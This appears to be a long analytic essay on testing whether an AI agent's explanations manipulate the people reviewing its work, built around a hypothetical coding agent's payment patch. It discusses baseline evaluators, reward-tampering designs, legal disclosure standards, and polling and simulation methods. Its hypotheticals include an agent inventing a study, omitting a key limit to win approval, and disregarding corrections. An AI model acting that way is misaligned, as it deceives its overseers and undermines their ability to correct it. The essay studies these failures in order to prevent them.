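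Judging whole policies condemns a lot of deceit, but this objection to deceit weakens as agents become more reliable and better at hiding their lies. People will also find the work of these agents hardest to check.

### Honest reasoning that misleads

Conversely, a process test can approve persuasion that makes a belief less accurate. Suppose the agent finds a real study, describes its methods and limits accurately, and gives the reviewer plenty of time to consider it. But the study's finding is wrong, and her credence in a false claim rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Her penalty rises from 0.16 to 0.49, although the agent neither deceived nor pressured her.

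One such error may be bad luck, but an honest agent that relied on outdated documentation would mislead reviewers repeatedly. Each of its explanations would pass a process test, and only checking them against the facts would reveal the problem.

### Requiring both kinds of test

A developer therefore has good reason to require both tests. Combining them into a single score would be risky, because a large enough gain in accuracy could offset a lie. A better rule would apply the process test to every message and the accuracy test to the agent's average results. Under this rule, the agent that invented a study fails even though the reviewer benefited. The agent with outdated documentation also fails, but the developer can treat that as a lack of competence rather than tampering.

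The process half of the rule is hard to apply. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems in measuring each. For example, applying a definition of intent may require access to a model's internal picture of the world, and asking people whether they noticed a hidden influence may prompt them to say yes. The Google DeepMind researchers had to rely on an AI judge to detect manipulative tactics, and used it only on policy conversations because they had not validated it on the others.

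A developer can still enforce narrower rules without settling what manipulation is. Several philosophers Noggle discusses think this is the right approach in general, and that people can identify and restrict particular harmful practices without a complete definition. For a coding agent, the developer could check that every study it cites exists and supports the claim, and could stop it from repeating a request after a reviewer refuses. Checking the citation would have exposed the invented study even if no one knew whether delays reduce failed payments.

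## Choosing the baseline evaluator

Checking an agent's citations restricts its methods, but a developer also needs a standard for the judgments that result. The accuracy test provides one only when the truth will eventually be known. No later discovery will show how many double charges are worth accepting for faster payments, so on such questions the developer has to use the informed-judgment test. Its result depends on who serves as the baseline evaluator.

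### Six baselines for one patch

The selective explanation of the card patch left out the 24-hour limit on refusing duplicate charges. Suppose the shop's program rarely waits that long to retry, so the patch would charge about one customer in 50,000 twice but let many payments that now fail go through. People who know all this can still disagree about whether to approve the patch. The reviewer rates it 3 out of 10 before the explanation and 8 after, so the change in rating passes if the baseline evaluator would rate the patch above 5.5.

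| Baseline evaluator | Rating | Reviewer's distance, before → after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reviewer without the AI | 3 | 0 → 5 | Fails |
| The same reviewer with the missing facts | 2 | 1 → 6 | Fails |
| The same reviewer after unlimited reflection | 6 | 3 → 2 | Passes |
| A reasonable reviewer | 5 | 2 → 3 | Fails |
| A payments expert | 7 | 4 → 1 | Passes |
| A group of five reviewers, averaged | 4 | 1 → 4 | Fails |

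These ratings are invented, but such differences could easily arise. Given the missing facts, the reviewer might rate the patch 2 because she once spent a month refunding angry customers. After unlimited reflection, she might decide that the experience had made her too cautious. Reflection would do little without the facts, because she couldn't work out when the refusals stop just by thinking about a thousand refused duplicates. The idea of a person with full information and unlimited time may also be incoherent.

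A reasonable reviewer has ordinary knowledge, care and priorities. This baseline is predictable, and it prevents one stubborn person from blocking every patch. But it leaves out good reasons that are particular to the actual reviewer's situation. For example, if many of the shop's customers live paycheck to paycheck, a double charge harms them more than usual, and this baseline would not account for that.

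The expert is the best choice when people disagree about how payments work. But the expert has no special authority on how much risk to take with customers' money, and someone who sees such errors every day may have become used to them.

Using a group can cancel out individual quirks, but not mistakes that its members share. The group's average may also be a rating that no member holds. If three members rate the patch 1 and two rate it 8.5, the average is 4, while the median is 1. But a developer can at least measure a group's judgment, because real people can study the facts and report what they think.

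The explanation passes under two of the six baselines even though it misled the reviewer about the facts. A developer who chose the baseline after seeing the result could approve almost any influence, so the baseline has to be fixed beforehand.

### The reviewer without the AI

The no-AI baseline has the same flaw as a ban on influence. An explanation can pass only if it leads the reviewer sooner to a view she would have reached anyway.

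This baseline is still attractive because no one has to decide what an ideal evaluator would think. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses two stand-ins for a person without the system: the person's initial preferences, and the preferences they would develop if a recommender showed them random items. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from either as a reason to investigate, and they accept that the method will penalize some harmless systems. Code review has no good equivalent of the random recommender, since random explanations would be gibberish. The closest substitute is probably a patch with no description.

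Experimenters also have to choose a baseline. The control group in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* read one-sided cards, so comparing it with the people who talked to the model shows how much more persuasive the conversation was than the cards. The comparison does not show how far either group's views ended up from what they would have thought after reading a balanced account.

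### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues try to design agents with no motive to tamper. An agent has a motive to influence something only if a causal chain runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one such chain runs through the reviewer's judgment. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to break it.

The first is *direct learning*, in which the agent treats the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it.

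1. The designer gives the agent a prior, $P(\Theta_*)$, over the reward functions the user might intend.
2. The designer specifies a likelihood, $P(D_{t+1}\mid\Theta_*,S_t,A_t)$, which is the probability of each piece of feedback $D_{t+1}$ given the intended reward function, the state of the world and the agent's action.
3. The agent updates its beliefs about $\Theta_*$ by Bayes' rule as feedback arrives.
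4. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those beliefs.

No action can change what the user intended. Feedback affects the agent's reward only by helping the agent choose better actions later, so its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

Suppose the agent thinks the shop's priority is equally likely to be safety or speed. It expects the reviewer to approve a risky patch 10% of the time if the priority is safety and 80% of the time if it is speed. If she approves without having been deceived, the agent's credence in speed rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If the agent deceives her so thoroughly that she would approve 95% of the time in either case, its credence stays at 0.5 when she approves, so deceiving her would just waste a source of information.

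This works only if the likelihood is right for reviewers who have been deceived as well as those who haven't. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$, so it cannot learn the likelihood from experience, and the designer has to supply it. One proposal models users as roughly rational people pursuing the intended task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that such a model does not cover feedback the agent has corrupted. An agent using it would treat approval it had obtained by deceit as real evidence that the shop prefers speed, and might dismiss a real correction as uninformative. To get the likelihood right, the designer would have to know which explanations make approval less informative, which is much of what the two tests are supposed to determine.

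Everitt and colleagues also make three assumptions, and code review could easily violate all of them:

- Feedback must not directly affect the world. But the reviewer's approval puts the patch into use, so the agent might want approval for its effects even if it revealed nothing.
- The intended reward must not depend on the feedback itself. It would if the shop wanted its reviewers to be satisfied.
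- Feedback must not reveal how the world works. A reviewer who comments that retries can take three days is revealing exactly that, and an agent might provoke her to get more such comments.

### Counterfactual reward functions

The second construction is the counterfactual agent, which relies on a fixed, minimally influential policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The agent learns how the user gives feedback and predicts the reward function, $\tilde\Theta_t$, that would be in force at time $t$ if $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ had been choosing the actions. It then tries to maximize

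$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t),$$

where the states $S_t$ are the real ones. The agent acts in the real world but scores the results by the judgment of a user it never influenced.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then set the reward function to favor diamonds. An agent that can predict this will collect diamonds. It gains nothing by stepping on the squares that flip the rewards, because those squares change only the actual reward function.

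*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an envelope. An agent whose goal is to maximize whatever reward someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead the reward that someone *would* have written had nobody turned the agent on. The paper shows that the same method can protect any process for learning a reward function from this kind of manipulation. For each way the world might be, the agent averages over what the process would have concluded under the fixed policy.

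An experiment tested this in a small grid where an agent asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money earns 10 if "banker" is correct, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if "doctor" is correct, and each step subtracts 0.1. The safe policy goes straight to the mother.

| What the parents would answer | Ordinary agent | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
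|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knows which answer it would hear and avoids it because "doctor" is worth less. The counterfactual agent has no reason to avoid the answer.

But the mother's answer counts as correct only because the safe policy goes to her, and the father's would be correct if it went to him. The construction prevents the agent from changing the baseline evaluator, but the designer still has to pick a good one. In the card patch example, if the safe policy submits code without any description, the baseline evaluator is an uninformed reviewer who rejects sound patches. Attaching the payment company's rules and the shop's retry schedule would give that reviewer the missing facts. A developer who wants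 an informed baseline should therefore have the safe policy provide that information.

Counterfactual reward functions require that the agent can learn how the user's feedback is produced, and that this process works the same way in the real and imagined worlds. They do not require a likelihood for corrupted feedback. The three assumptions behind direct learning also apply, but to the reward function instead of the feedback.

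The most worrying failure is that the agent may ignore a real correction because the reviewer would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy never submits a patch that affects payments. The agent's patch goes live, customers complain about double charges, and the reviewer adds a penalty for any change to the duplicate check. Under the safe policy, nobody would have been charged twice and she would have had no reason to add the penalty, so the agent disregards it. The agent is especially likely to disregard corrections of its own mistakes.

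Everitt and colleagues suggest letting users replace the learning process. The agent would be designed to plan as if that process will never change, so it would have no reason to resist the replacement. If the counterfactual method caused trouble, users could switch the agent to the reward function actually in force. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

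*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) classifies the counterfactual method as one of several possible baselines. Another is to learn a model of a reviewer's preferences, freeze it and use it to reward the agent. The agent cannot manipulate the frozen model, but the model will also never account for the 24-hour limit if the reviewer did not know about it when the model was frozen.

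### Averaging over possible futures

A person the agent leaves alone may still fall victim to someone else. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) therefore reject what happens by default as a standard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which is mainly about how to train an AI model to reveal what it knows about events that people cannot see. They expect their methods to detect blatant tampering, such as faked camera images, but not subtle manipulation that works for reasons people don't understand.

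One example is a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, a person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. They can find nothing wrong with the reasoning that led them there, so their informed, considered judgment would approve of the result.

But before watching, the person would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing the futures that looked equally good beforehand. In almost all of them, the person thinks that a life spent making paperclips is a bad outcome. The future with the marketer's advertisement is the exception, so the person's judgment in that future gets little weight. Nobody has to understand how the manipulation worked, or even know that it happened.

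The reviewer's baseline would be her average credence, $b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is her credence after reading the $i$th of $N$ messages that she would have been equally willing to read. Suppose that 97 of 100 such messages leave her with a credence of 0.2 that a patch is sound, and three leave her at 0.8. The average is 0.218. If the agent picks one of the three and moves her from 0.3 to 0.8, her distance from the baseline grows from 0.082 to 0.582, and the message fails the test.

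Christiano and colleagues also provide a counterexample. Suppose that people stay sane only in roughly the atmosphere they are used to, and that in most others they would go mad too slowly for an observer to notice. If the AI averages over many possible atmospheres, the method treats the mad conclusions as the right ones, because people go mad in most of those atmospheres.

The same thing can happen with explanations. Suppose only three of the 100 messages mention the 24-hour limit. Those three leave the reviewer with a credence of 0.05 that the unsafe patch is sound, and the other 97 leave her at 0.8, so the baseline is their average, about 0.78. A message that mentions the limit and moves her from 0.3 to 0.05 takes her further from the baseline, so it fails the test. Averaging protects her against rare manipulation, but it also penalizes messages that include a fact most others leave out.

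Christiano and colleagues handle the atmosphere case by treating the average only as a presumption, which other arguments can override. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people are adapted to. This argument works for air but is less useful for explanations, because there is no natural environment for reviewing payment code. The developer would instead have to decide in advance to give more weight to messages that contain all the known limits.

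The method also depends on predicting what people would think in futures that never happen, including futures in which a rival chose a different manipulation. Christiano and colleagues call this their best current guess and say that making it precise may remain an open problem even if the rest of their program succeeds.

Their proposal also has people in one possible future judge a different future, so that an AI cannot improve its score by making its inhabitants easy to please. This related idea is easier to apply. A developer can approximate it by having a second reviewer, who has not read the agent's explanation, judge how the patch turned out.

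### A person deliberating alone

Nearly a decade earlier, Christiano (2012) had tried to completely specify the ideal evaluator in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano's proposal places a mathematical model of one person's brain in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer. The person can think for as long as they like, create a pleasant place to live and build a community of colleagues. The AI's goal is whatever the person finally decides on. The AI only has to reason about how this process would probably end, not run it.

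Isolating the person is meant to keep persuaders out. In the online discussion of Christiano's summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader worried that the AI might still influence the person's decision. Another replied that the process should take no input from the AI, and that the person should not simulate the AI until they could do so safely. Other readers thought the person might become resentful, procrastinate endlessly in an artificial paradise or end up caring more about the simulated world than the real one. Christiano accepted that the person's values might shift in such a world. For example, someone who discovered they were hypothetical might change their mind about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

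*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post, objects that the proposal hides ethical choices in technical ones. Someone must decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even hunger is a problem, because hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, but a mind that had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who are.

Christiano considered the proposal the first precise goal that was not obviously terrible, but not an adequate solution. Its precision is useful because it exposes choices that the phrase "what she would think on reflection" leaves vague. *On the limits of idealized values* raises the more basic doubt that any such process has a privileged claim to authority. People can decide to trust one process to some degree, but they can do the same with many other processes that reach different conclusions.

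By 2021, Christiano and colleagues preferred shorter steps. In their version, a person picks the near-future self, or another person, whose judgment they would most trust. That person picks the next, and so on until someone is wise enough to judge the distant future. Small errors could build up, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people already take this risk in ordinary life. A reviewer needs only the first step. Her baseline could be herself tomorrow, after a night's sleep and an hour reading the payment company's documentation.

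### Patients, consumers and the EU AI Act

Courts have been choosing baseline evaluators for decades in medical cases, where they decide which risks a doctor must disclose before a patient can give informed consent. British courts long relied largely on expert opinion, so a doctor had usually disclosed enough if a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed no more.

The UK Supreme Court abandoned that standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which created a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows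 or should know that this patient would. Using both baselines protects patients with unusual concerns without expecting doctors to guess them. In the card patch example, the agent would have to disclose the 24-hour limit if a reasonable reviewer would care about it, or if this reviewer had ever mentioned her month of refunds.

Courts must also decide what the patient would have chosen if the doctor had told her. In *Montgomery*, the court considered the particular patient and concluded that she would probably have had a caesarean. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court instead asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because patients who have already suffered the harm judge with hindsight. Hindsight will also affect a reviewer's answer if the developer waits until customers complain before asking whether she would have approved the patch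 with all the facts.

EU consumer law relies mainly on an idealized person. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts consider the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". According to the directive's preamble, this is not a statistical test, so a court can decide how such a person would react without surveying anyone. Setting a high standard for the average consumer favors persuaders. For example, if a circumspect reviewer would have asked how long the payment company keeps refusing duplicates, the agent's omission would not count as misleading, however many real reviewers it fooled. The directive partly addresses this by using the average member of a vulnerable group as the standard when a practice is likely to affect that group in particular. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice also accepted that cognitive biases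 can impair an average consumer's decisions.

The EU AI Act combines several baselines in one clause. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The list of techniques is a process test, and the informed-decision clause is about the person's ability to decide, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* says the article defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

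"Otherwise" refers to what the same person, who may be badly informed, would have decided without the technique. The prohibition therefore doesn't cover deceiving someone into a decision they would have made anyway, even if a fully informed person would have decided differently. The clause covers "a person or a group of persons" without mentioning an average person, so a system that deceives only a few unusually trusting people could still violate it.

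## Estimating what informed people would judge

A developer who chooses an informed baseline evaluator has to estimate what that evaluator would conclude, usually before any such person has considered the question. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades because they want to know whether people vote in their own interests. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* describes the view that a person's interests are their "fully informed" preferences. In Jane Mansbridge's version, which the book quotes, a fully informed person would know what it was like to live with the consequences of each choice, so researchers have to use a much weaker standard in practice.

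### Predicting informed opinion from surveys

One method uses people who are already well informed to predict what everyone else would think. Delli Carpini and Keeter, Bartels, and Althaus all applied versions of it to American surveys:

1. Record each person's choice, background (such as age, sex and income) and level of political knowledge.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the choice from background, knowledge and the interactions between them. The interactions allow knowledge to move different groups in different directions.
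3. Set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leave their backgrounds unchanged, and predict their choices again.

As an invented example, suppose a company asks programmers whether they would accept faster payment retries that occasionally charge a customer twice. Some have handled refunds ($g=1$) and others have not ($g=0$). Each takes a quiz on payment systems, scored from $k=0$ to $k=1$. The fitted probability of a yes is

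$$P(\text{yes})=0.30+0.20g+0.40k-0.60gk.$$

| Group | Share of programmers | Average quiz score | Yes now | Yes if $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never handled refunds | 60% | 0.25 | 40% | 70% |
| Handled refunds | 40% | 0.50 | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.35 | 40% | 54% |

The two groups agree now, but the model predicts that their views would diverge if they were fully informed. Overall support would rise by 14 points. Individual probabilities of support would change by an average of 22 points, more than the overall rise, because some increases and decreases cancel out.

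Bartels found a similar pattern in *Uninformed Votes*, a 1996 study of the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed voter. Much of this difference canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. In a later article, *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels put voters' actual choices about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

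These estimates assume that uninformed people would vote like informed people with similar backgrounds if they learned more. But informed people may differ in ways the survey missed, such as how well they reason or whom they talk to. In the invented example, perhaps most of the high scorers who have never handled refunds work for payment companies, and they said yes because their employers profit from speed. If so, teaching the other programmers about payments would not raise their support to 70%.

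Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, tried to reduce this problem by following the same voters over time. He matched voters who were similar at the start of a campaign and compared those who became better informed with those who did not. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but the difference was no longer significant by November. In Mexico's 2000 election, a difference remained on election day. The American result suggests that some of the gap Bartels measured came from other traits of knowledgeable people, although matching can only account for traits the survey recorded.

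Well-informed and poorly informed people can share the same mistakes, so Sekhon does not conclude that American voters choose as they would with perfect information. The method can only predict the views of people as knowledgeable as the best-informed people in the survey. Bartels measured knowledge with interviewers' five-point ratings of how informed each person seemed. If none of the surveyed programmers knew about the payment company's 24-hour limit, the simulated "fully informed" programmer would not account for it either.

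Sekhon also points out that if everyone were well informed, candidates and the news media would behave differently. His comparison therefore estimates how one voter would choose with more knowledge, but cannot show who would win if every voter were informed. Similarly, if every reviewer understood payment systems, coding agents would probably learn to write different explanations.

### Letting people reconsider

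Another approach is to inform people and ask them again. In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) counted a vote as correct if the voter would have chosen the same candidate with full information.

In one experiment described by Rutgers University, people followed a mock presidential primary, voted, and then read briefing books on their chosen candidate and a rival. When the primary had four candidates, a computer picked a rival whose views closely resembled those of the chosen candidate. The researchers encouraged people to change their minds, without embarrassment, if the new information warranted it. About 70% kept their original choice.

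That figure may be biased in several ways. People like to appear consistent, which would make them keep a bad choice, but the encouragement to reconsider may have pushed others to switch. The rival was similar to the candidate they had chosen, which made the test hard, and switching between two similar candidates may not matter much. But participants reviewed only one rival, so some who kept their vote might have preferred a third candidate.

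Few surveys can give everyone a briefing book, so Lau and Redlawsk also developed a measure that uses ordinary survey answers. It combines experts' judgments of where the candidates stand with each voter's views on the issues and on which issues matter. In *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk report that the two measures agreed in over 74% of cases in the experiments. Two unrelated measures that each counted 70% of votes as correct would agree 58% of the time by chance. Lau and Redlawsk (2001) repeat an estimate that about 75% of voters chose correctly in what were then recent US presidential elections. The survey measure uses voters' current priorities, so it cannot detect voters who would change them if they knew more.

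A developer could adapt the briefing-book experiment to measure persuasion. Suppose 100 reviewers judge a patch after reading the agent's explanation and another 100 judge it without one. All 200 then study the complete test logs, the payment company's rules and the shop's retry schedule, and judge the patch again. If 45% of the first group and 30% of the second reverse their verdicts, the explanation moved reviewers away from their informed judgments. The second group is necessary because some reviewers would reverse their verdicts even without the explanation. But reviewers who have already accepted the explanation may read the logs looking for confirmation, so the agent's influence can carry over into the second judgment, which serves as the baseline.

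### Deliberative polling

A *deliberative poll* tries to find out what the public would think after considering an issue properly. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 answered the same surveys without attending.

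Support for the proposals, rated from 0 to 10, changed by very different amounts:

| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Let fewer refugees resettle in the US | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 3.7 → 4.54 | 8.9 → 9.06 |
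| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 2.96 | 8.1 → 7.94 |

The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Neither party's change on the Green New Deal was statistically significant. The control group's views barely changed, so news events that month are unlikely to explain the large shifts.

The choice of briefing material could have biased the results, although experts with opposing perspectives and a nonpartisan committee checked it. To limit social pressure, the organizers took no votes, kept the questionnaires confidential and trained moderators to hide their own views. But participants came to dislike the other party less over the weekend, so some may have moved toward the other side because they liked the people they met, rather than because of the arguments.

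Discussion itself seems to change people's views. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their views little or not at all. A reviewer who read a file alone might therefore reach a different judgment than one who discussed it with colleagues, even if both had the same facts.

The new opinions may not last, either. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, the participants became more moderate in the short run but eventually went back to their old views. They may have forgotten the arguments, or they may have escaped the influence of the group. Their opinions at the end of the weekend would be the better estimate of their informed judgment only under the first explanation.

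Researchers have begun to use such polls as a standard for AI influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans. Most discussed policy proposals with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest talked to a model about travel. For 65 proposals, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. There was no such association after the travel conversations.

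This is encouraging, but weaker than passing the informed-judgment test. The comparison uses average changes, so it does not show that each person moved toward an informed view. For example, suppose that becoming informed would move every user up by 1 point. If half the users move up by 3 points and the other half move down by 1, the average still rises by 1 point, although no user moved by the right amount. The spread of opinions grew slightly after the conversations, although not significantly more than in the control group, while it shrank in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

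They also warn that polls go out of date, and that a model could differ from a poll because the model provided better information. They therefore advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend investigating large differences case by case.

### Giving one judge the full text

In many debate experiments, including those in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), only the debaters can read the text they argue about. A judge who also reads the text can stand in for the informed evaluator.

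In some of these experiments, the answer key already comes from informed readers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly, but that most of five readers with only 45 seconds got wrong. The accuracy test and the informed-judgment test therefore agree on these questions. This selection leaves out questions on which informed readers disagree, so the results may not apply to such questions.

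Judges without the text can still see parts of it through quotations, and 13 of the 16 judges surveyed after Khan and colleagues' debate experiments said they mostly relied on these. The hidden-text arrangement is therefore a fair model of a reviewer who sees verified excerpts from a log, but not of one who has to trust the agent's summary.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared the same AI judges with and without the source material. In one example, a system had to find the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and answered that the passages it had retrieved did not include this figure. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one included a price range.

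On a larger set of factual claims, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on faulty and faultless items. Guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source mattered far more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. But judges with access still made many mistakes, so their verdicts only roughly estimate what an ideally informed evaluator would conclude.

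The choice of material could also bias a full-access judge. Judges shown only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of their ability to find errors, so a short briefing may be enough if someone unbiased selects it. Adding accurate material can also make a judge less precise. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision gained from the article, so more of the judge's complaints were unfounded.

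For the card patch, a developer could randomly assign some reviewers to read the agent's explanation and others to read the code and all the relevant records. With enough reviewers, random assignment would make the groups similar even in ways nobody measured, which Bartels could not do with survey data. The developer could then use the full-access group's judgments to estimate what the average reviewer would conclude with full access, though not what any particular reviewer would.

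Reviewers may not understand the records even when they have access to them. Carro and colleagues note that an expert may have better tools or more ability than a judge, as well as access to text hidden from the judge. A reviewer who has the retry schedule but cannot follow the code that uses it still lacks some of what the baseline evaluator would know.

### Simulating informed people with language models

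Language models could make all this much cheaper if they could predict how real people would respond to information. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this against a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, the researchers created 498 simulated participants using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real participants. The simulated participants read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six.

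| | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to resume, before any information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% |

These are shares of those who took a side. Every simulation ended with a majority against resuming construction, the opposite of the real result. When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly what the real panel had recommended, however, all six gave the correct answer.

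Many of the changes in opinion also had little to do with the debates. The final results were similar when the simulated participants saw only their own earlier statements. In another test, they read an argument against their current position. When the researchers attributed it to the participant's own previous turn, 81–93% switched sides, but they were much less likely to switch when it was attributed to a fellow participant. Thoughtful replies in a transcript are therefore poor evidence that a simulation shows how people would respond to one another.

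The simulation left out much of the real event, which lasted three days and included expert presentations, and the models had only five facts about each person. But the models also did badly at predicting ordinary survey answers. On eight policy questions, their answers differed from those of real Koreans by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. No model correctly predicted which of two demographic groups would be more supportive in more than half of the comparisons.

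If a developer used simulated reviewers to evaluate a coding agent, the reviewers might also share the agent's blind spots and so agree with it for the wrong reasons. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to bring out arguments and perspectives for people to consider. For the card patch, several models could list everything that might make the retries unsafe, and the developer could check the list and add it to the file that human reviewers read.

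## Objections to the fully informed evaluator

Surveys, briefing books and simulations can estimate an informed evaluator's conclusion only if such a conclusion exists. Philosophers have doubted that it does since at least the 1980s, in a debate about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Their objections matter little for the review of a card patch but are serious for larger choices that an AI system might influence.

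### Informed desire as a person's good

On the simplest desire-based view, something is good for you if you want it. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. People can also fail to want what would benefit them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to.

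*Full-information accounts* define a person's good by what they would want if they knew everything relevant. Richard Brandt's 1979 version relies on a process called cognitive psychotherapy, in which people repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. In a passage quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that this repetition "would actually diminish it". If a reviewer's dread of payment changes faded as she went over the refund records, the dread was irrational by this standard. The book's objection is that "actually" doesn't help, because Brandt is still describing something that hasn't happened.

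Peter Railton developed another version in two 1986 essays, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003). *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) retells his example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk when clear liquids would help him. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him.

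Brandt and Railton were trying to say what a person's good consists in. A developer who uses the informed-judgment test needs only a reasonable standard for an AI system's influence, so some objections to Brandt's and Railton's accounts don't apply to the test. But the test has a problem if nobody could be fully informed, or if a fully informed person's opinion would have no bearing on the actual person.

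### Lives that nobody can compare

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. In outline:

1. To say which of several lives would be best for someone, a fully informed evaluator must know what each would be like for the person living it.
2. Descriptions cannot convey this for every life. Some lives have to be lived to be known.
3. So the evaluator has to live them, either remembering the earlier ones or forgetting them.
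4. If she remembers them, they change how she experiences the next one.
5. If she forgets them, she never has all the lives in mind to compare.
6. So nobody can be informed in the way the account requires.

Sobel illustrates the fourth step with first kisses. After a few kisses, a person can no longer find out what another would have been like as a first kiss.

The evaluator might try to avoid the fifth step by rating each life while she is living it, but she would still need a rule for combining the ratings, and full information does not determine which rule she should use. Suppose an AI assistant encourages the reviewer to leave her job and enter a convent. As a nun, she would rate the convent 9 out of 10 and programming 2. As a programmer, she would rate programming 7 and the convent 4. Adding the ratings favors the convent by 13 to 9, but counting one vote from each life gives a tie.

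Connie Rosati published a related argument in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes her example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Either life would change what a person could appreciate, whereas eating licorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

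This argument fails at its second step when applied to the card patch. The payment company's rules and the shop's retry schedule are written down, and the reviewer can read one without distorting her understanding of the other. If she needs to know what a double charge is like for someone with little money, she can ask a few customers.

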